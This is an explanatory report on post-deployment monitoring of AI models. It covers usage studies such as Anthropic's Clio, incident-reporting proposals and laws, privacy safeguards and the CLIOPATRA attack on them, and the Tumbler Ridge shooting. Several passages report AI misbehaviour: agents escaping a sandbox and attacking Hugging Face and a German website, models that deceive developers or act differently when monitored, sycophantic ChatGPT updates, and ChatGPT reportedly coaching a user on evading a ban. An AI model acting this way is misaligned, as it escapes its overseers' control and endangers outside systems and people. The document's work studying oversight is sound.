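Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on two public collections of chatbot conversations. In WildChat, which researchers gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models, many people wanted prompts for an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website for comparing models, contained more attempts to test what the models could and would do. Programming was common in both, but their other main uses differed markedly from Claude's. A developer that designed tests around public data could therefore miss how its own users behave. The Claude study has a similar limitation, because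 it excluded business customers and its findings may not apply to other companies' models.

### Usage studies in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic now does such research regularly for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January 2026 report added measures of how complex each task was, how much autonomy Claude had and whether it succeeded. The March 2026 report covered one week in February, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts its sample at one million conversations.

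By June, Anthropic was sampling conversations every day. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. American users also asked far more tax questions just before the April filing deadline. Continuous sampling is useful for safety as well as economics, because a single week's data can miss intermittent misuse.

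Researchers can't tell from conversations alone what happens to people afterwards. Anthropic tried to learn more by linking the answers of about 9,700 survey respondents to their use of Claude. People who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own work. But their optimism isn't evidence that their jobs are safe, and Anthropic warns that its respondents don't represent the general population.

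A larger change is the growth of agents, systems in which a model carries out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic acknowledges in the June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. In chat and Cowork, its product for office tasks, a typical conversation that produced a blog post involved 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, its programming agent, a typical session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Anyone monitoring agents can therefore learn less from the user's messages and must pay more attention to what the model did.

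Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with agents, in Claude Code and in products that other companies had built on Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude Code's longest stretches of independent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The increase was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had come to trust Claude with more ambitious tasks, and that the product had improved. If so, testing each new model before release would not have predicted the change. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people to see whether people without programming experience could direct an agent through complex work.

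Other developers study their users too. Tamkin and colleagues mention earlier research on 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 10,000 with ChatGPT. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also studied Bing Copilot, tracking how conversations changed over time. Microsoft's filters removed details such as phone numbers before the researchers received the data. Language models then classified the conversations, and the researchers analysed only the labels and measurements. Unlike clustering, classification suits questions that researchers have already framed.

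Researchers outside the AI companies have found ways to study real use without the companies' records. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from people who had agreed to share them for payment. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with programming agents, collected from public code repositories and from programmers who had opted in to sharing their logs. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a public dataset of more than 28 million agent actions from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It includes the agents' reasoning and their failed sessions. Nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and about a quarter have no record of which model it was using.

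Outsiders can check and reanalyse public data like this, but not Anthropic's private conversations. However, people who sell their chat histories or publish their code choose what to reveal, and someone running a fraud is unlikely to share theirs. The developer's own records are therefore still a much better source for studying deliberate misuse.

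## The view that monitoring should answer to the public, and what the law requires

The public knows about Anthropic's keyword spammers only because the company chose to describe them, and outsiders can't check how many other operations it found or missed. A company also has reasons not to look hard for harm its own product causes, since it could lose customers or face lawsuits over what it finds.

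Regulators can't judge how serious a danger is when the company warning of it keeps its evidence secret. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned publicly that advanced AI poses biosecurity risks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, point out that the evidence comes from internal studies that Anthropic had not published.

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments and the public to learn more. The proposals differ mainly in who would report and what.

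### Connecting what different companies know

Even an honest company sees only part of the harm its model causes, because many people use the model through another company's product. Duolingo, for example, built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both companies process what learners type, but business customers often expect the company that runs a model to keep their data private. If the product harms someone, the complaint may reach neither company.

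In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to collect three kinds of data and connect them. Integration data show which businesses and industries use which models. Application data show what people do with the resulting products. Incident data record harm and near misses, and include surveys and economic statistics that might reveal slower effects such as lost jobs.

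In one of their examples, job applicants complain that several employers rejected them unfairly. Each complaint looks like one employer's problem, but if integration data showed that all the employers' software ran on the same model, a regulator could investigate the model instead.

Under this proposal, the companies that run models would report total use, broken down by industry and region. Companies that build products on the models would report what people use them for and how far the model can use tools such as a web browser. Governments and their AI safety institutes would use these reports to decide which risks to tackle first and which safeguards to seek. The usage totals would also supply some of the exposure data that incident databases lack.

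Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start with cheap steps, such as searching public sources for cases of harm, and then ask companies for data. Voluntary requests are quick, but most of the answers may come from companies on good terms with the government. Legislation would require the others to respond. In Britain, a 2017 law already lets the Office for National Statistics compel businesses to answer its surveys.

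Companies are likely to resist sharing figures on who uses AI for what, because these could show rivals where to find customers. But Stein and colleagues note that promising companies complete confidentiality has created conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries. Totals could also show that recruiters rely heavily on one model, but not whether it treated a particular applicant unfairly.

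Stein and colleagues cite research finding that accident investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Collecting information may achieve little where nobody has the money or authority to act on it.

### Reports of serious events

Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University propose a system for reporting adverse events, a term from medicine for harm that occurs when people use a product. To design it, they reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the rules of 11 systems in fields such as medicines, aviation and cybersecurity.

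The proposal would require the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger people. Businesses and ordinary users could report less serious harm voluntarily. A central office would receive the reports and pass each one to the agency with expertise in that field, so a report about a faulty medical device would go to the FDA. The agency could then issue a warning, order a recall or ask Congress for powers it lacks. Other developers could use anonymised reports to fix the same faults in their own models.

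The list of severe events would be short at first so that reports were consistent and the agency could handle them. Regular reviews could then extend it. California's legislators have similarly extended the state's data breach law, amending it several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, including biometric data.

Such a system would cost less than licensing or auditing every model, which matters because regulators have little money. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. But somebody still has to read the reports and investigate them. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that universities could help, and cite RADAR, a partnership that academics and regulators set up in 1998 to investigate reactions to medicines. RADAR found dangers in cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither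 clinical trials nor routine reporting had detected.

Gailmard and colleagues concede that the focus on severe events might direct scarce resources towards speculative dangers, and they say that this doesn't make existing harms such as bias less important. A biased answer may never be severe enough for a developer to have to report it.

### Reports from the people affected

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting system better suited to such harms. Anybody affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it, including people who don't use it, such as a user's family or the patients of a doctor who uses it. An administrator would combine the reports and act when they formed a pattern.

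The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body. A developer can change its model quickly, but it can also ignore the reports. A government agency or charity can't change the model, though it can go to court or to the press. A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up appointments is in between. If its clinicians' reports showed that the tool often got medication schedules wrong, the hospital could tell them to check for that error and press the supplier to fix it.

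Some patterns are visible only when an administrator compares how often different groups complain. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans from a bank that uses an algorithm to decide, and 2,000 of them belong to one ethnic group. A charity collects 100 complaints of unfair treatment, 60 of them from that group. The group's complaint rate is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%, compared with 40 ÷ 8,000, or 0.5%, for everyone else.

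The group's complaint rate is six times as high, either because the algorithm treats its members worse or because they are more likely to complain. If the charity is confident that they are at most twice as likely to complain about the same treatment, it can conclude that they suffered at least three times as much unfair treatment per applicant. But if they were six times as likely to complain, equal treatment would produce the same figures. One method that Dai and colleagues describe relies on such a limit to how much reporting rates can vary.

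The American system for reporting reactions to vaccines shows the value of combining reports. Doctors first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in individual patients who had received a Covid-19 vaccine. Later analysis of the combined reports helped establish that the extra risk was confined to younger men. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them.

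Social media already brings some problems with AI to light, but unreliably. In April 2025, ChatGPT users posted many examples of the model flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas after an update, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded less decisively. That problem was harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the response was also weaker because the stories were personal and less likely to go viral. They know of no mainstream public reporting system for AI like the one they propose.

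### The gaps that NIST identified

In March 2026 NIST published the study by Rao and colleagues as AI 800-4. Staff drafted a set of monitoring categories from the first 23 papers they read, and had three language models suggest categories from the abstracts. The study also drew on three workshops. One was for 33 people from federal agencies and another was for 26 outside experts. The third had 157 attendees, who discussed the draft categories. Two reviewers then sorted what attendees had said.

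| Type of monitoring | What it checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Monitors often have no correct answers to compare with the system's |
| Operational | Whether the service stays reliable | Logs are scattered over many computers |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of what they get | Developers know little about who users are or what they intend |
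| Security | Attacks and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Many organisations don't look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society | Incident records miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Workshop attendees discussed human factors more than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected how people interact with AI.

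Gaps such as a lack of trusted standards and poor information sharing affect every kind of monitoring, including incident reporting. One attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?" Rao and colleagues found that each public incident database had its own criteria, and that the databases relied heavily on news coverage. Attendees also mentioned a lack of incentives to report. They didn't agree on who should monitor AI systems or who should put things right after an incident.

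This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it can't show how common each difficulty is. The workshops were small, and the organisers chose whom to invite and worked from notes instead of recordings. The study also doesn't establish which remedies would work.

### What companies must report, and to whom

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and for general-purpose models. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents.

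Companies have more time to prepare for these duties than the Act first allowed. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but the developer of the model behind it may have duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. The article applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training a model took more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaching it until August 2026.

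The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It turns the Act's "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties and face fines of up to $1 million for each failure to report an incident. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks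 they find in their own use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law in many respects but sets a shorter deadline. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

| Law | Events that companies must report | Deadline | Recipient |
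|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
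| California SB 53 | Death or injury after a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's parameters; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

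California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. A fraud that cost thousands of people their savings could fall well below that threshold. The law also doesn't require companies to read their users' conversations, so a developer that does little monitoring may not have much to report.

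No report filed under any of these laws appears to be public. New York's law is not yet in force, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that California exempts its reports from public-records requests. The state is due to publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the reports, starting in 2027 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Until then, outsiders can't tell whether California has received many reports or none.

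### An attack that fell outside the law

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous AI as examples of what companies would have to report. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was both, but the law did not require OpenAI to report it. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

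KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons the incident slipped past the law: the attack didn't kill or injure anyone or cause a catastrophe, and the law exempts safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. That exemption makes sense for a test that provokes a model to misbehave in a closed environment, but much less once the model has left that environment and attacked another company.

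The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let outside investigators examine what its agents had done. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which agents had taken over a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it, and SB 53 didn't cover this incident either.

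Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies may be complying but have had nothing to report under such a high threshold.

In September Newsom ordered officials to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The officials published their proposals on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a plan for wider incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under the plan, the state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Companies don't have to follow these recommendations unless legislators act.

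### Silence, noise and legal risk

Critics of reporting systems doubt that people will report what matters. Gailmard and colleagues accept that voluntary systems miss many events, even when the law protects those who report. People who recognise the harm may still find the form too much trouble. A legal duty to report helps with companies, but the company still judges whether an event meets the definition, and it may not report one if it thinks the chance of discovery is small.

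More than one source of reports is therefore useful. SB 53 requires the state to provide a way for the public to report critical incidents (bill text published by Sidley Austin). The law also protects employees who assess the risk of such incidents if they report concerns (CalMatters, 2025).

If every wrong answer counted as an incident, an agency might overlook a serious failure among the complaints. Gailmard and colleagues would avoid this by keeping the list of incidents that must be reported short, but SB 53 shows that a short list can leave out an event almost everyone would want to know about. It might be better to require reports of any unauthorised attack by a model on an outside system, whether or not it hurt anyone. Such attacks should be rare enough for an agency to investigate each one.

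A large number of reports is less of a problem for Dai and colleagues, because their method needs many small complaints to find a pattern. Their difficulty is deciding which reports to believe. They suggest that an administrator could verify a sample to estimate how reliable the rest are.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that SB 53 would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harm. This is a reasonable objection to the documents that companies must write on catastrophic risk, but a poor one to incident reporting, which concerns events that have already happened.

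The fear of legal consequences is harder to address. A company that reports an incident gives regulators and lawyers evidence against it. Gailmard and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, under which a company that reports promptly and openly would escape punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. American aviation has a similar rule. Pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator agrees not to suspend their licences over what they report.

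The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot who reports an error has little to gain from having made it, while an AI company may have earned money by releasing a model too early. Protecting the company from fines could give it less reason to be careful. Stein and colleagues advise governments to decide whether a reporting system is mainly for learning or for holding companies to account, since the purpose determines what should happen after a report. A safe harbour suits near misses because others can learn from them before anyone is harmed. It is harder to justify after serious harm, though it could still let victims sue.

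Companies may also be more candid if their reports stay confidential, but that candor doesn't require the secrecy California has chosen. All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some access to their data. NASA publishes pilots' reports with the names removed. Outside researchers have found early signs of dangerous drug interactions in the FDA's public database of reactions to medicines, which they could not have done from a yearly summary.

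## The view that monitoring intrudes on users, and how well privacy protections work

Privacy critics object to usage monitoring, even when it finds real abuse, because somebody who asks a chatbot about a debt or a rash hasn't decided to report anything and may not expect the company to analyse the conversation. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA, by contrast, decides what to disclose.

### What conversations reveal

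People often have to describe their circumstances to get a useful answer from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists a bankruptcy and a serious illness among the things an intruder might try to learn about a user. A person might tell a lawyer about the bankruptcy and a doctor about the illness, but a chatbot company can hold both conversations under one account.

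Critics also worry about how else people could use monitoring tools. Anthropic uses Clio to learn what people want from Claude, but an advertiser could use a similar tool to find out who is pregnant or looking for a new job, and a government could use one to find out who is planning a protest.

Tamkin and colleagues concede that someone could misuse a tool like Clio "in ways that interfere with privacy or civil liberties". The civil society experts they consulted also raised the question of government access to the data. Anthropic limits who can use Clio, has it collect summaries instead of full conversations where possible, and doesn't let analysts break down use by location. These rules are sensible, but a company with different motives could drop them, and they wouldn't stop a court from ordering Anthropic to hand over the data it holds.

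Monitoring could cause some harm even if no one misuses it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the results might expose something sensitive about a small community without identifying any member. They also accept that some users may find the tool invasive and trust the assistant less. That loss of trust would matter most to people who use the assistant for subjects they find hard to discuss with anyone else.

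Clio's developers defend it partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Without such software, Anthropic would either know little about how people use Claude or need staff to read far more conversations, which would intrude more on users and could distress the staff. Anthropic also used Clio to find where safety classifiers were flagging innocent people, so Clio may spare some users from suspicion.

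### Four layers of protection

Anthropic treats information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Suppose a baker in such a village asks Claude to help her write to her creditors, and mentions her name, the bakery and the village. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, four layers protect her:

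1. Claude summarises the conversation under instructions to omit private information. The summary might mention only a letter to creditors.
2. Clio groups the summary with similar ones and discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. Claude names and describes the remaining clusters, again under instructions to omit private information.
4. Claude reads the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

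Three of these layers rely on Claude to identify private details. If each missed one private detail in ten, and the misses were independent, one detail in a thousand would get past all three. If they all missed the same details, one in ten would get through. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated.

To test the layers, they had a Claude model score text from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (the text identifies an individual) to 5 (it identifies nobody). They counted text that scored 1 or 2 as private. A score of 3 means the text narrows the possibilities to several thousand people, for example by mentioning a family visit to a particular town.

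About 10% of the original conversations (roughly 500) contained private information, compared with about 1.5% (75) of Claude's summaries of them. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

Claude was also the judge in this test, which is a weakness. Clio's final layer uses the same scale, so a detail that Claude doesn't recognise as private could get past both. Tamkin and colleagues checked the judge on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after adding fictional private details to about half of them, and Claude classified 98% correctly. That result is reassuring about obvious details such as names and addresses, but less so about details that would identify the baker only to a neighbour who already knows part of the story.

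The scale also measures how easily a reader could identify someone, not how sensitive the information is. A description that mentions a disease but no name could score well.

### The version for safety investigations

Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* mentions near the end that the company uses "a different version of Clio" to improve its safety systems. That version lacks two of the four privacy layers.

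| | Research on ordinary use | Safety investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of accounts and conversations in a cluster | Yes | No |
| Final check of cluster descriptions for private information | Yes | No |
| Staff can trace results to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Analysts, and sometimes outside researchers and the public | A small number of authorised staff |
| Traffic | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some traffic from developers who build on Claude |

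These differences make sense because a minimum cluster size would hide small groups of abusers, and Anthropic could not have removed the keyword spammers without tracing their accounts. But they also mean the test on 5,000 conversations is evidence only about the research version. If the safety version placed the baker's letter in a cluster of apparent loan frauds, authorised staff could find her account and read the conversation. Her privacy would then depend on how well Anthropic controls access and how carefully its staff judge what they read.

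Clio's descriptions may not help investigators judge fairly. In the appendix, Anthropic warns researchers that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" about users. One reason is that the instructions tell Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. An investigator who starts from such a description could unfairly suspect everyone in the cluster.

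Research can also lead to enforcement. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company passes aggregated results to its Safeguards team when a study reveals violations of its rules. Those results don't identify anyone, but the team could presumably look for the same pattern using the version of the analysis tool that does.

### Tests by outsiders

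In spring 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions but saw only clusters and totals, and Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it.

Anthropic also gave a privacy laboratory at Imperial College London the descriptions it planned to publish. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify users from them. Anthropic based its standard on the British data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who will use any public resource to identify someone. It assumed this person also had the best AI models available.

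The testers did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Although this exposed no user, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

This is good evidence that the published descriptions are hard to trace to individuals. However, the standard covers only outsiders who work from what Anthropic publishes. It does not cover the company's internal use of the tool, including the safety investigations.

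*CLIOPATRA* found more serious weaknesses. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and ran it on real WildChat conversations mixed with 100 synthetic medical ones. They tested whether an outsider who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the patient's disease from the cluster descriptions.

When Claude models ran the copy, the outsider named the right disease for 39 of the 100 patients. Educated guesses from the known facts alone were right for 22, so some of the 39 were probably guesses. In a stricter version, the outsider answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease, and all 17 of its answers were correct. With Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it gave 65 answers, and nearly all were correct.

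These trials used samples of about 1,000 conversations. In a further test with Claude models, the outsider knew five symptoms and again answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease. The outsider learned the disease of 26% of patients in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a sample of 10,000 and 2% in a sample of 100,000. The 2% was two patients, which is too few to show that such answers are always right, but it does show that a large sample doesn't protect everyone. Most of the tests left out Clio's final check, though *CLIOPATRA* reports separately that such checks missed major leaks.

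Claude's summaries mentioned the disease in 49 of the 100 medical conversations even before anyone tried to extract information. Anthropic's figure of 1.5% is consistent with this because it came from ordinary conversations and counted only details that could identify someone.

The researchers argue that the Imperial test didn't rule out their method, because it didn't cover outsiders who interfere with a study in progress. They add that publishing the results gives such people a motive. Anthropic judged interference possible but "far out of proportion to the reward", partly because an outsider wouldn't know when the company was sampling or what question it was studying.

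Anthropic is probably right about most users, because their conversations are unlikely to be in a given sample. Its answer is less reassuring for a patient whose acquaintance is determined to learn about them, because neither side can say how large the risk is. One of the three researchers behind *CLIOPATRA* works at Google and helped design a rival to Clio, so it would be useful for others to repeat the tests.

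### What a formal guarantee offers and costs

Some privacy methods, of which differential privacy is the best known, set a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal. Tamkin and colleagues considered such methods but found them difficult to apply to Clio, because it produces detailed descriptions in ordinary language.

Imagine two sets of conversations that are identical except that only one includes the baker's letter. A method of analysis is differentially private if it is almost equally likely to produce any given result from either set. Formally, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set of possible results S:

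Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the method, including the random noise it adds. The number ε limits how much one conversation can affect the results, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so including the baker's letter can make a result at most 65% more likely, apart from the allowance δ. This limit holds whatever an intruder already knows about her, and Clio has no equivalent limit.

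Differential privacy doesn't hide general findings. If a study of chatbot use showed that most village bakers were in debt, readers might suspect that a particular village baker was too, even if she had never used a chatbot.

The noise makes small groups hard to see. Suppose each conversation counts once towards a category's total and ε is again 0.5. A standard method would raise or lower the total by about two on average, which is trivial for a category of 10,000 conversations. But in the invented example used earlier to explain Clio, only three accounts wanted praise for a blender, so the error would be nearly as large as the group.

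Unusual words are a further problem, because publishing one could reveal that somebody had typed it. To keep the chance of publishing a word that appeared in only one conversation to one in a million, the method would publish only words whose noisy count exceeded about 27. A brand name that appeared in just the three blender requests would have about a three-in-a-million chance of being published.

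A Google Research team built this kind of protection into Urania, a system for studying chatbot conversations, and compared it with a version modelled on Clio (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *URANIA*, 2025). Urania groups the conversations with a differentially private method and extracts keywords common enough to publish. It writes its summaries from these keywords, so the protection doesn't depend on a model spotting and removing private details.

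Google has since used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. The resulting paper, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026), summarizes the earlier comparison. In that comparison, an attempt to work out whether a particular conversation was in the data revealed little with Urania compared with the alternatives, and evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those without formal privacy protection.

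The preference is surprising because protecting privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues relied partly on language models to assess the summaries. Another is that an overview of common uses loses little by omitting rare details, though an investigator looking for three suspicious accounts would need exactly those details.

Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who discussed the same illness in ten conversations would have weaker protection. Ten conversations with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined ε of 5, and e^5 is about 148, so together they could make a revealing result far more likely.

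Differential privacy suits published research, but it cannot protect people during enforcement. It requires that removing one conversation barely change the results, whereas an investigator needs results that identify particular accounts. A company could use it to notice a very large spam operation, but would need identifiable records to stop it.

### When a company sees a threat

Monitoring can also reveal that a user may be about to hurt someone. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a Canadian town of about 2,000 people. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier, and the company had banned it without telling the police.

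Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf* repeats an anonymously sourced Wall Street Journal report that the suspect in the Canadian rampage had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police.

OpenAI decided that the shooter's conversations didn't meet its threshold for reporting her to the police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it avoids reporting too many people because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reports raise privacy concerns. After the attack, it gave the police information about her use of ChatGPT.

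The ban hadn't kept the shooter off ChatGPT either. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* describes a letter in which OpenAI told Canada's AI minister that it had discovered her other account only after the police named her. OpenAI promised better detection of people who evade bans, a direct contact for Canadian police and stronger procedures for reporting "an imminent and credible risk". That wording is almost the same as the threshold OpenAI had applied in 2025, so the last promise seems to concern how staff handle such cases more than how serious a threat must be to be reported.

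In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published details of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had reportedly given her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). OpenAI faced several lawsuits over the attack. British Columbia's attorney general said the article had shocked her, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The federal government thought the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). The journalist who wrote the article was still seeking answers from the company.

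OpenAI had detected the first account, and its staff had recognised the danger well enough to argue about it. The failure was an error of judgement rather than a lack of monitoring, although it is easier to see in hindsight. Detecting the second account might have required more intrusive measures, such as checking users' identities.

A company that has seen a threat owes something to the people at risk. The law already recognises similar duties in other settings. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while an AI company often has only text that might be fiction, research or a joke.

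With millions of users, even an accurate classifier can flag far more harmless people than attackers. If 10 out of 10 million users were planning an attack, a classifier that flagged nine of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 harmless people, or roughly 1,100 for each attacker it caught. Reporting everyone it flagged would send the police to the homes of thousands of innocent people, and could discourage people with violent or suicidal thoughts from discussing them.

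Trained staff therefore have to review such cases. Reporting a user to the police only when an attack is imminent seems too strict, because a credible threat can justify a call even if nobody knows the date. OpenAI could also publish how many users it reports and how many of those reports the police found credible, which would let outsiders judge its threshold without reading anyone's conversations.

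Legislators would have to carefully define any duty to report threats. If the duty covered only threats a company had seen, the company could avoid it by looking less, but if it covered every threat the company could have found, the company would have a reason to read everything.

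## How much of real use can be anticipated before release

The main reason for developers to analyse their users' conversations is that testing a model before release can't find every problem. Developers can't test as many conversations as a popular model has in a day, and their tests may not resemble what people go on to do.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after a clean set of tests:

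(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If people hold 10 million conversations a day with the model, a rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 failures a day.

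The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. OpenAI uses the same arithmetic to calculate that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour whose true rate is about 0.003%. Most test sets are much smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

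The same problem affects self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. The number of miles a fleet must drive without a death is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

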